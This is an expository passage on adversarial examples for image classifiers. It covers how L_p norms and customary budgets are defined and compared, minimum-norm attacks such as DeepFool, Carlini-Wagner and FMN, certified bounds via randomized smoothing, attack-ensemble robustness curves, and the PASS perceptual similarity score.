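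The perturbations that the uncapped attacks found depended on their large changes. On CIFAR-10, Shirian and colleagues took these finished perturbations and reduced every change larger than 16/255 to that size. One attack's success rate fell to 47% and another's to 4%, although both succeeded on about 92% of pictures when the cap applied throughout the search. Most of these pictures therefore had nearby adversarial examples with small, widely spread changes, but the uncapped attacks had found different ones.

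The comparison also depends on how well the uncapped attack searches. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier of a different design, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of pictures without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so a perfect search would succeed at least as often without the cap. Keeping 95% of the uncapped attack's success is therefore a weaker result when that attack searches poorly.

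Classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples gave mixed results. One attack lost more than 5% of its success at every cap tested on two classifiers trained against L_∞ perturbations, one on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. This is expected, because such training makes a network resistant to small changes to all pixels at once but leaves it vulnerable to large changes to a few pixels. A second attack kept its success on the ImageNet classifier even at 4/255, but it had fooled that classifier on only 6% of pictures to begin with.

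### How small changes add up

The L_∞ solution changes every pixel, and its effect grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to argue that adversarial examples need no complicated explanation. If a linear classifier has n weights with an average absolute value of m, and an attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the score changes by εmn, while the L_∞ size stays at ε however large the picture is. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the score changes by about 0.8 for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, and by about 150 for an ImageNet photograph with 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values. If the weights were equal in size and each pixel moved up or down at random, the score would typically change by only εm√n, which is smaller by the same factor of √n that Fawzi and colleagues found.

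Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on logistic regression, a linear classifier, which they trained to tell 3s from 7s. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Their one-step attack is exact for this classifier because the gradient points the same way everywhere.

The argument holds only if the original score grows more slowly than n, as it does when each pixel is only weakly related to the label. If every additional pixel added as much evidence for the correct label as an attacker could remove by changing it, larger pictures would be no more vulnerable under L_∞.

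Whether adding pixels makes a linear classifier more fragile also depends on the norm. If all n weights equal m and the score is s, the distance to the boundary is s/(mn) in L_∞, s/(m√n) in L_2 and s/m in L_1. If s grows as √n, adding pixels makes the classifier more fragile in L_∞, leaves it unchanged in L_2 and makes it more robust in L_1.

Tramèr and Boneh use an artificial problem to show that a classifier can be forced to choose between robustness in one norm and robustness in another. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which usually matches the label, and many weak features, each slightly correlated with the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of +0.02 for one label and −0.02 for the other, and random noise of standard deviation 1. Their sum averages ±200 with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum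 is right about 98% of the time. Shifting every weak feature by 0.04 against the label, an L_∞ perturbation of size 0.04, reverses the average and makes this classifier almost always wrong. The classifier is more robust in L_1, because moving a typical sum to zero takes a total change of 200.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has the opposite weakness. An L_∞ perturbation smaller than 1 cannot change the feature's sign, but an L_1 perturbation of size 2 can replace +1 with −1. Tramèr and Boneh proved that any classifier for this problem has an error rate of at least 50% when averaged over L_∞ attacks with a budget of 0.04 and L_1 attacks with a budget of 2, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They say that their distribution is much simpler than real data, but the result shows that calling a classifier "robust" has no settled meaning unless the norm is specified.

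### Converting one norm into another

For any perturbation with n entries,

‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖_2 ≤ √n ‖δ‖_∞ and ‖δ‖_2 ≤ ‖δ‖_1 ≤ √n ‖δ‖_2.

The L_2 and L_∞ sizes are equal when only one entry changes. When all n entries change by the same amount, the L_2 size is √n times the L_∞ size. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and √3,072 is about 55.4. An L_∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) therefore allows an L_2 size of up to 8/255 × 55.4, or about 1.74. The table applies the same reasoning to the three budgets most often used for CIFAR-10.

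| Budget | Largest L_1 size it permits | Largest L_2 size | Largest L_∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_∞ of 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| L_2 of 0.5 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L_1 of 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |

None of these budgets contains another. The L_∞ budget allows perturbations whose L_2 norm is more than three times the L_2 budget, while the L_2 budget allows a single colour value to change by 0.5, which is 16 times the L_∞ budget. The L_1 budget allows 12 colour values to change by their full range, or nearly all 3,072 to change by 1/255 each.

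Robustness under one norm guarantees some robustness under another, but the guarantee is often weak. A classifier that withstands every perturbation with an L_2 size of 0.5 also withstands every perturbation with an L_∞ size of 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255. In the other direction, robustness at an L_∞ size of 8/255 guarantees robustness only at an L_2 size of 8/255, because an L_2 perturbation may change only one colour value.

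The choice of norm can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, built perturbations on undefended networks and tested them on an MNIST network trained to resist L_∞ attacks. An attack that limits L_∞ fooled the network on 99.9% of digits, and its perturbations averaged 270.5 by L_1, 13.3 by L_2 and 0.8 by L_∞. An attack that penalises L_1 and L_2 together fooled it on 94.5%, with averages of 34.3, 4.2 and 0.97. The second attack's perturbations are therefore much smaller by L_1 and L_2 but larger by L_∞. Sharma and Chen argue from the pictures that L_∞ alone is a poor measure of visible distortion, but settling that would require tests on people.

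### The customary budgets

Researchers tend to test at the same few budgets so that their results can be compared. The table's CIFAR-10 and ImageNet budgets are the reference values Scionis and colleagues list for AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The MNIST budgets come from Tramèr and Boneh. All the budgets assume pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | L_1 | L_2 | L_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
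| MNIST | 10 | 2 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.5 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 40 | 3.0 | 4/255 |

L_0 has no established benchmark. Papers also commonly use budgets other than the benchmark values. Tramèr and Boneh trained their CIFAR-10 classifiers at an L_∞ budget of 4/255 and an L_1 budget of 2,000/255, or about 7.8. Shirian and colleagues used an L_1 budget of only 4 against ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, and their attacks still succeeded on about 90% or more of the pictures.

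Goodfellow and colleagues gave two reasons for particular L_∞ budgets. The first is that a classifier should not respond to changes too small for an 8-bit image to record. This would justify a budget of about 1/255, well below the 8/255 and 4/255 now in use. The second applies only to MNIST, where nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper, so a classifier should tolerate changes of 0.25 in either direction. People can still read the altered digits.

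The MNIST budget of 0.3 comes from a network that the Madry Lab at MIT trained to resist attacks of that size, and from the lab's public competition to attack it. Sharma and Chen repeated the training with other budgets. At 0.3, the network classified 98.2% of unaltered digits and 91.1% of attacked ones correctly. At 0.4, both figures fell to 11.35%, the score for answering "1" every time, since 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are 1s. The customary budget is therefore close to the largest at which this training method works. No method could work at 0.5, because an attacker could turn every pixel of every digit the same mid-grey.

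The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet budgets are less well justified. Scionis and colleagues call the use of one fixed budget arbitrary, and they found that the choice of ε changes how defended models rank. The budgets also represent different amounts of change on different datasets. ImageNet's L_2 budget of 3.0 is six times CIFAR-10's 0.5, but an ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many colour values. If the change is spread evenly, ImageNet's budget allows about 2.0/255 per value and CIFAR-10's allows about 2.3/255.

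### Units that look alike

Two papers can report the same number for perturbations of very different sizes, most often because they use different pixel scales. Some researchers write pixels from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255. Moving from the first scale to the second multiplies L_1, L_2 and L_∞ by 255 and leaves L_0 unchanged. An L_∞ budget of "8" nearly always means 8/255, since no pixel can change by more than 1 on the 0–1 scale. The scale is harder to recognise from an L_1 budget. Shirian and colleagues tested one defended ImageNet classifier at an L_1 budget of 255. This is a total on the 0–1 scale, although it looks like a pixel value, and it is equivalent to turning 255 colour values from fully off to fully on.

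Networks may also rescale their inputs. The 0.007 that changed GoogLeNet's answer was one 8-bit step on that network's input scale, but would be nearly two on a 0–1 scale. Goodfellow and colleagues also report an attack on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1. They applied it to preprocessed pictures whose values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the perturbation can't be read as three times the size of 8/255.

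A reported L_2 figure may be a total length or a root mean square. Szegedy and colleagues searched for perturbations with the smallest total length but reported the root mean square, which is smaller by a factor of √n, or 28 for MNIST. Their distortion of 0.058 for a small network is therefore an L_2 size of about 1.6, just under the MNIST budget of 2. For the "ostrich" pictures, 0.0065 corresponds to an L_2 size of about 2.5, not far below the ImageNet budget of 3.0, if the average covers all 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 picture. Carlini and Wagner add to the confusion by describing L_2 as the "root-mean-square" distance, although their formula does not divide by n.

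Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report a relative size, the L_2 size of the perturbation divided by the L_2 size of the picture. For GoogLeNet the average was 0.0019, or about 0.2%. Multiplying every pixel value by 255 does not change this ratio, but the picture's brightness does, so the same perturbation counts as larger on a dark photograph than on a bright one.

The L_0 size of a perturbation depends on whether the researcher counts pixels or colour values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs, so the largest possible L_0 size for a CIFAR-10 picture is 1,024. Counting colour values separately raises the maximum to 3,072. An attack that changes 30 pixels may therefore have an L_0 size of 30 in one paper and 90 in another.

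## How the smallest perturbation is estimated

A successful attack on a picture gives an upper bound on the size of its minimal perturbation. If an attack finds an error at a distance of 0.5, the nearest error is at most that far away and may be much closer. A proof that no error exists within 0.2 gives a lower bound, so together they place the minimal size between 0.2 and 0.5. A failed attack gives neither bound. Carlini and Wagner note that proofs are much harder to produce than attacks, but an attack that often fails may give an upper bound too loose to be useful.

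Defensive distillation is a defence that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. It seemed to reduce the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that found adversarial examples for every picture they tried. The earlier attacks had missed nearby errors that already existed.

### One step along the gradient

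The cheapest attack is the single gradient step described earlier, which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(g).

Goodfellow and colleagues call this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a linear classifier for all ten MNIST digits to 99.9%. A deep network made fewer errors but assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

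This attack has a fixed budget, so to estimate a minimal size with it, a researcher keeps the direction and raises ε until the label changes. The estimate can be poor because the gradient at x gives the best direction for raising the loss only over a very short step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets the method could not get every picture misclassified, even when ε was very large.

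Projected gradient descent (PGD) improves on a single gradient step by taking many small steps. It recomputes the gradient each time and moves the image back inside the perturbation budget whenever a step leaves it. Most later attacks contain some version of PGD.

### DeepFool's repeated linearisation

DeepFool, the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, searches for the minimal perturbation directly. It treats the network as linear around the current picture, calculates the nearest point on that linear classifier's boundary, and moves there. Because the network is not linear, the new picture usually isn't quite on the true boundary, so DeepFool computes new gradients and repeats this until the label changes.

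With one pixel and two labels, DeepFool's iteration is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. Suppose the score is x² − 0.25, the label changes when the score becomes negative, and the pixel starts at 0.9. The score there is 0.56 and its slope is 1.8, so the linear approximation puts the boundary 0.56/1.8 ≈ 0.311 away. The first step moves the pixel to 0.589, and two more move it to 0.507 and 0.50004. The steps keep approaching the true boundary at 0.5 without crossing it, so DeepFool multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02, which takes the pixel to about 0.492. The final perturbation is 2% larger than the minimum of 0.4.

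With many pixels, the error can be larger. Each step is the shortest route from the current picture to the approximate boundary, but several such steps together may not be the shortest route from the original. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the method is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. It usually stopped within three steps, and its perturbations were slightly smaller than those of the 2013 penalty method. The table gives the average L_2 size of the perturbations relative to that of the picture, and the time per picture.

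| Classifier | DeepFool | Penalty method of 2013 | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) | 1.0 (20 ms) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) | 0.12 (180 ms) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | not tested | 0.047 (80 ms) |

The last column overstates the weakness of the gradient sign method. The researchers used one ε for a whole dataset, the smallest that caused 90% of the pictures to be misclassified, so most pictures received a larger step than necessary. The method is also designed to keep the L_∞ size small, not the L_2 size. When they measured both attacks by L_∞, the gap for LeNet on MNIST fell from a factor of five to a factor of 2.6.

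A loose estimate can also mislead someone who only wants to know whether a defence helps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 network on gradient sign examples and tracked its robustness with both attacks. Estimates from the gradient sign method overstated the effect of the training and did not show a loss of robustness after the first pass through the data.

### Carlini and Wagner's penalty search

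Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty approach of 2013 but changed the loss. Let Z_t be the score of the label the attacker wants, before the network converts its scores into probabilities, and let Z_other be the highest score of any other label. Their L_2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(Z_other − Z_t, 0).

Here c multiplies the loss rather than the size, so the attacker looks for the *smallest* c that produces label t. The second term is zero once t's score is at least as high as every other label's, and from then on the attacker minimizes only the size. In the earlier example with three labels, the usual loss raised pixel q further than necessary. With this loss, the search raises p to 0.5, leaves q unchanged and stops at the boundary.

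To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attack writes each new pixel value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searches over w, which can be any number. It runs a gradient-based optimiser for one value of c, then lowers c if the result has label t and raises it if not. In tests comparing different losses, Carlini and Wagner adjusted c 20 times and allowed 10,000 optimiser steps each time. The attack can also start from several random points near the picture, in case one search gets stuck in a local minimum. Finally, it rounds the pixels to 8-bit values. If the rounded picture no longer has label t, the attack changes pixel values one at a time until it does.

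The choice of loss had a considerable effect on perturbation size. On MNIST digits with randomly chosen target labels, the average L_2 size was 4.35 with the usual training loss and 3.47 with the loss above. Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that a network often gives one label nearly all the probability for an unaltered picture, so small changes hardly affect its probabilities. For one loss based on probabilities, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, roughly 500,000 times as steep. A value of c large enough to start the search is then far too large near the boundary, where the loss term outweighs the penalty on size.

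L_0 has no useful gradient, so the L_0 attack uses the L_2 attack repeatedly. After each adversarial example is found, the algorithm restores the pixels that contribute least to their original values, then runs the L_2 attack again, changing only the remaining pixels. When the attack fails, the algorithm returns the last set of pixels that worked. No pixel in that set appears unnecessary, but a smaller set of different pixels may exist.

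According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the three attacks consistently gave lower average distortion than the earlier methods Carlini and Wagner compared them with, including DeepFool and the gradient sign method. Their main drawback is the amount of computation they need, since each new value of c requires another complete search.

### A budget that shrinks and grows

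*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces the fast minimum-norm (FMN) attack, which avoids the search over c by running a fixed-budget attack and adjusting the budget as it goes. Each round sets the budget ε, takes a gradient step towards a more confident error, and then moves the perturbation back inside the budget.

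Until the attack finds its first error, it sets ε from the linear distance formula, dividing the remaining score difference by the dual norm of the gradient and adding the result to the current perturbation's size. When the current picture is an error, the attack multiplies ε by 1 − γ, and never lets ε exceed the smallest successful size so far. When the current picture is not an error but an earlier one was, it multiplies ε by 1 + γ. The fraction γ decreases over the run, so the swings around the boundary shrink.

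Suppose the true minimum is 0.40 and, for simplicity, every round finds an error if the budget contains one. Starting at 0.50 with γ = 10%, the attack succeeds at 0.50, 0.45 and 0.405, then fails at 0.3645. γ then drops to 5%, and the attack fails at 0.383 and succeeds at 0.402. That is its best result so far, and later rounds with smaller γ can improve it. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later version, begins with no limit on ε so that the attack can explore freely in its first steps.

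FMN works for L_0, L_1, L_2 and L_∞ with small changes to the step that enforces the budget. In every untargeted CIFAR-10 test, the perturbation came within 10% of its final size in fewer than 100 queries on average, where a query is one run of the image through the network.

Comparisons with other attacks show how much an estimate can depend on an attack's settings. Pintor and colleagues measured the median L_1 distance to an error for the Madry Lab's MNIST network. The two other attacks in the table, FAB and BB, both move along the decision boundary to look for the point closest to the original input.

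| Attack | Best settings chosen for each digit | One setting for all digits |
|---|---|---|
| FAB | 3.08 | 225.7 |
| BB | 5.81 | 49.83 |
| FMN | 2.95 | 4.18 |

All six cases use the same network, so its true median distance is the same in each, and at most 2.95. Someone who ran FAB with one setting would have overestimated it by a factor of at least 76. FMN was not always the best attack. On another MNIST defence, the median L_2 size of its perturbations was 0.94, while DDN, an older attack that also adapts its budget but works only for L_2, reached 0.79.

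*AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks in over 800 configurations. Very few outperformed the rest, and some had faults that kept them from finding better solutions or running at all. So an attack's upper bound on the smallest perturbation may be loose because of a programming error, even if the algorithm is good.

### Proving that no closer error exists

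An exact verifier determines whether a classifier makes any error within a given distance of a picture. One example is Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, whose result for the aircraft network combines both kinds of bound. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, report that no exact method had by then handled networks with more than about 100,000 activations, and that networks of that size needed special training that restricted what they could learn.

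Conservative verifiers are faster because they can leave some cases undecided. One kind calculates an upper limit on how quickly the scores can change. If the correct label leads by 2 and no perturbation can reduce that lead by more than 10 per unit of L_2 size, the nearest error is at least 0.2 away. Another kind tracks the range of possible values through the network. Suppose a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and two units each pass it on unchanged. Their difference is always 0, but a verifier that keeps only a separate range for each unit has to allow any difference from −0.2 to 0.2. This overestimate can grow over many layers until the verifier cannot certify a picture that is safe.

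Randomised smoothing gets round the problem by changing the classifier. Given any base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel and returns the label that f is most likely to give the noisy picture. Let p_A be the probability of that label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every perturbation with an L_2 size below

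R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.8) ≈ 0.842. Suppose σ = 0.5, and f labels 80% of noisy copies "frog" and 15% "truck". Then Φ⁻¹(0.15) ≈ −1.036, and R = 0.25 × (0.842 + 1.036) ≈ 0.47. If "frog" is the correct label, R is a lower bound on the size of the minimal perturbation for g.

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. An attacker who moves x by δ also moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. Consider all base classifiers that label a share p_A of the original cloud "frog". The one that loses the most "frog" labels when the cloud moves has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. "Frog" keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud reaches that boundary. With two labels, p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula gives this same distance. No larger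 radius can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone, because some base classifier with those probabilities fails just beyond R.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph, and accepted a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was wrong. They also set p_B to 1 − p_A, which would reduce the radius in the frog example to 0.42. Because p_A is estimated from a sample, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

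On ImageNet, they certified correct answers on 49% of pictures at an L_2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, and 12% at 3.0, which is the customary budget. Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The classifier used for the 0.5 radius was right on 67% of them, and the one used for 3.0 was right on 44%.

These bounds apply to the minimal perturbations of g, not to those of f. The upper bound from an attack on an ordinary network and the lower bound from a smoothing certificate built from the same network therefore apply to different quantities. The smoothing bounds are also much weaker outside L_2. For a photograph with 150,528 colour values, an L_2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an L_∞ radius of only 0.5/388, about a third of one 8-bit step.

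### From distances to a curve

Suppose two minimum-norm attacks have searched for errors on the same five pictures. The classifier already gets the first picture wrong.

| Picture | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The smaller distance is the better upper bound, so the last column is the best available estimate of the minimal sizes. The robustness–perturbation curve for these estimates starts at 80% when ε = 0 and drops to 60% at 0.2, 40% at 0.4, 20% at 0.7 and 0% at 1.0. The true curve can never lie higher than this one, and it lies lower if the true minimal sizes are smaller than these estimates.

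Each picture adds a strip to the area under the curve. The strip is one fifth high and as long as the picture's distance, so the total area equals the average distance, which is 0.46 here.

A fixed-budget test gives only one point on this curve. The usual tool for this test is AutoAttack, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes as an ensemble with no settings for the user to choose. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, the boundary attack FAB, and Square Attack, which makes random changes without using gradients. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using different attacks helps because one attack can fail almost completely on some classifiers while another still works, and because attacks with similar success rates often succeed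 on different pictures.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a set budget. It covered more than 120 defences when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used it for testing. Using the same attack and budget for every entry makes the scores comparable, but only at that budget. At ε = 0.5, the classifier above scores 40%, while a second classifier with distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65 scores 60% and would rank higher. At ε = 0.7, the second classifier scores 0% and the first scores 20%.

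Minimum-norm attacks give the whole curve from one set of runs, and they are not necessarily weaker at a given budget. Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with PGD on two ImageNet networks, at one budget for each of L_1, L_2 and L_∞. FMN had the higher success rate in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other.

### "Adversarial Frontiers"

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed replacing the single-budget test with curves from an ensemble of minimum-norm attacks. They used 30 defended classifiers, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures for each combination of classifier and norm. The ensemble contained seven attack algorithms, and only FMN and one other covered all four norms. One of the seven was a new version of AutoAttack's PGD that adapts its budget as FMN does. They aimed each algorithm at each of the nine most likely wrong labels and, where the algorithm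 allowed it, ran it from five random starting points.

For each picture, they kept the smallest distance that any attack had found, as in the last column of the table above. They call the resulting curve of accuracy against perturbation budget the *attack frontier*. An attack's optimality index, a measure taken from *AttackBench*, shows how close its own curve comes to the frontier. Both curves are compared within a rectangle whose height is the classifier's ordinary accuracy and whose width is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The index is the area of the rectangle above the attack's curve, divided by the area above the frontier.

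In the five-picture example, the rectangle is 0.8 high and 1.0 long, so its area is 0.80. The area under the frontier is 0.46, so the frontier removes 0.34. Up to a budget of 1.0, the area under attack A's curve is 0.50, so it removes 0.30 and its index is 0.30/0.34, or about 88%. The area under attack B's curve is 0.52, so it removes 0.28 and its index is about 82%. Together, the two attacks have an index of 100% by definition.

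Running the whole pool on every new defence would take a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues looked for combinations that needed fewer queries. They counted each pass through the network, forward to get scores or backward to get gradients, as one query. Starting with an empty ensemble, their algorithm repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack run raised the average index most per extra query. They built ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries using 17 of the defences and kept the other 13 for testing. The smallest L_0 ensemble gives 3,200 queries to an algorithm called σ-zero, 600 to another and 200 to FMN.

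For each ensemble, the table shows the number of held-out defences, out of 13, on which it matched or beat AutoAttack. "Whole curve" compares optimality indices, and "usual budget" compares robust accuracy at the usual ε.

| Norm and comparison | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_1, whole curve | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| L_2, whole curve | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| L_∞, whole curve | 9 | 10 | 10 |
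| L_1, usual budget | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| L_2, usual budget | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| L_∞, usual budget | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The largest ensemble improved most on AutoAttack in L_2, by 1.5 percentage points on average. For one ImageNet defence, it reduced robust accuracy at the usual budget to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. In L_∞, the norm on which most research has concentrated, AutoAttack was better by 0.2 points on average at the usual budget. AutoAttack does not cover L_0, but the largest ensemble's index there was at least 98.1% on every held-out defence.

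The whole-curve comparison may slightly favor the ensembles. AutoAttack does not produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. Where a falling curve flattens out, a straight line between two of its points lies above it, which makes AutoAttack appear weaker than it is. Many of the differences are also small. In L_∞, nearly all the indices for both the ensembles and AutoAttack are above 98.5%.

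The saving in queries also depends on the defence. AutoAttack used up to 7,006 queries per picture on the held-out defences in L_2, above 4,000, but fewer than 4,000 on all five ImageNet defences, where most of the largest L_2 improvements occurred. However, those figures are for one budget, and an AutoAttack curve requires a run at every budget.

Rankings at a single budget change so much with ε that Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by the whole curve. For each picture, they take the largest distance that any defence achieved. These distances give a *defence frontier*, the curve of an imaginary classifier that is as robust on each picture as the best real defence for that picture. A defence's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under this frontier.

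This removes the need to choose ε, but not the need to choose a norm. The top CIFAR-10 defence in L_∞, with a score of 87.7%, came 16th of 20 in L_2. A defence trained against L_1 attacks came first in L_1, third in L_0 and L_2, and 16th in L_∞. Because the area is an average distance, a classifier that is moderately robust on every picture can get the same score as one that is very robust on some and fragile on the rest.

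### The gap below the frontier

An optimality index of 100% means that an ensemble has matched the best attacks in the pool, but the true minimal perturbations may still be much smaller. If picture 5 in the example had an error at 0.3 that neither attack found, the curve and the indices would be the same. The 13 held-out defences show that the choice of ensemble carries over to new defences, but they can't show whether the ensemble's distances are close to the true ones, because the same pool of attacks produced their frontiers.

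Every attack in the pool also needs the network's gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences that hide gradients or contain steps with no gradient, and they suggest adding attacks that work without gradients. Defensive distillation looked strong for a related reason. AutoAttack has some protection against this problem that the ensembles lack, because its Square Attack does not use gradients. A new attack can lower the frontier but not raise it, and a lower frontier would reduce the index of every existing ensemble that had not found the same errors.

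The same limitation affects comparisons between defences. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence early if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000. They illustrate this with two CIFAR-10 defences in L_∞ and conclude that one is less robust than the other at every perturbation size. More queries can only lower the new defence's curve, but the established defence's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it too. In their example the gap is so wide that a reversal seems unlikely. To prove the ranking at a given perturbation size, they would need a certified lower bound on the established defence's accuracy that is higher than the new defence's accuracy under attack.

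## PASS: why it was proposed and how it is computed

The attacks and curves described so far all use an L_p norm to measure the size of a perturbation. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, argued that these norms match human perception poorly and proposed the perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS). To compute PASS, an algorithm first aligns the changed picture with the original, which undoes small shifts and rotations. It then computes the structural similarity index (SSIM), an existing measure of how alike two pictures look. PASS is 1 if the aligned pictures are identical and lower if they differ, so a larger perturbation usually means a lower score.

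### The case against L_p norms

From the start, researchers described adversarial perturbations as imperceptible. Rozsa and colleagues point out that Szegedy and colleagues and Goodfellow and colleagues both assumed this without making it part of the definition. Even the minimal perturbation may be easy to see in some images, and a fixed limit on the norm keeps perturbations invisible only if the norm matches how visible the change is to people.

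Rozsa and colleagues cite *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) as evidence that L_p measures are not well matched to human perception, and say that the paper reached this conclusion. Sabour and colleagues altered pictures so that a network's internal activations resembled those for a completely different picture, usually changing each colour value by at most 10 out of 255. Their original remark, made to explain their choice of norm, is milder. They concede that L_∞ is not the best available measure of what people can tell apart and name SSIM as a better one, but they prefer L_∞ to L_2. They were satisfied that a limit of 10 left negligible visible distortion.

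*Image Quality Assessment* (2004), which introduced SSIM, makes a stronger case, at least against L_2. Wang, Bovik and colleagues altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, adjusting each so that the mean squared change was about 210. This put all five copies at the same L_2 distance from the original, with a root-mean-square change of about 14.5 out of 255. The copy with a uniform shift in brightness and the one with stretched contrast still look good, but the blurred copy and the heavily compressed one look poor.

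Rozsa and colleagues' own argument is mostly about geometry. Suppose a 28 × 28 picture is black on the left half and white on the right, and the edge between them moves sideways by one pixel. The 28 pixels along the edge each change by the full range, so the perturbation has an L_1 size of 28, an L_2 size of √28 ≈ 5.3 and an L_∞ size of 1. These exceed the customary MNIST budgets of 10, 2 and 0.3, respectively. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) repeats the argument, noting that people can hardly see a slight rotation or shift that has a large L_p size.

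They add that L_∞ can be misleading even when the pictures are perfectly aligned. If a single pixel on the edge turns from black to white and the other 783 stay the same, the L_∞ size is 1, the largest possible. This objection applies only to L_∞, since the L_1 and L_2 sizes of that change are also 1 but fall within the budgets for those norms.

According to the paper, L_p definitions therefore have two opposite faults. They can accept a change that people would notice, because the smallest perturbation may still be visible. They can also reject a change that should count, because a harmless shift has a large norm. A better measure of visibility would fix the first fault, but fixing the second also requires deciding which visible changes to allow.

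### From "imperceptible" to "plausible"

Rozsa and colleagues want a looser standard for "imperceptible" than one that allows only changes below the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that an observer detects. In their view, a natural reading of the word should also allow small shifts and rotations that people can notice, as long as the result is still plausible as a picture of the same thing. They argue that a network should not get such pictures wrong.

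Their example is an attack on a face verification system. Two photographs of one person from different viewpoints differ noticeably, but a human operator accepts both as views of the same face. If a photograph is very noisy or has its aspect ratio reversed, the operator may still recognise the person but would probably notice that something is wrong with the picture.

Plausibility is a looser standard than requiring that nobody notice the change, but stricter than requiring only that the true label stay the same. The pirated boxing match, for example, keeps its label but would not pass as an untouched broadcast. Plausibility makes most sense when the person checking the input has no original to compare it with. The operator at the face scanner sees only the new photograph, so a slightly different angle raises no suspicion.

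"Imperceptible" is a loose description of this, and the paper uses the word inconsistently. It introduces PASS as a test of whether an image is plausible as another view of the same input, but later presents a minimum PASS as a way to require that perturbations be imperceptible.

### Aligning the pictures

The alignment step looks for a homography, a transformation that moves every point of a picture according to a single 3 × 3 matrix H. To find where the point (u, v) goes, multiply H by the column (u, v, 1) to get three numbers (u′, v′, w′). The new position is (u′/w′, v′/w′). A shift of one pixel to the right, for example, has the matrix

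1 0 1
0 1 0
0 0 1

which sends (u, v) to (u + 1, v). Other entries rotate, enlarge, stretch or slant the picture, and the bottom row can add perspective, so that parallel lines converge. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant has no effect, which leaves eight numbers to choose.

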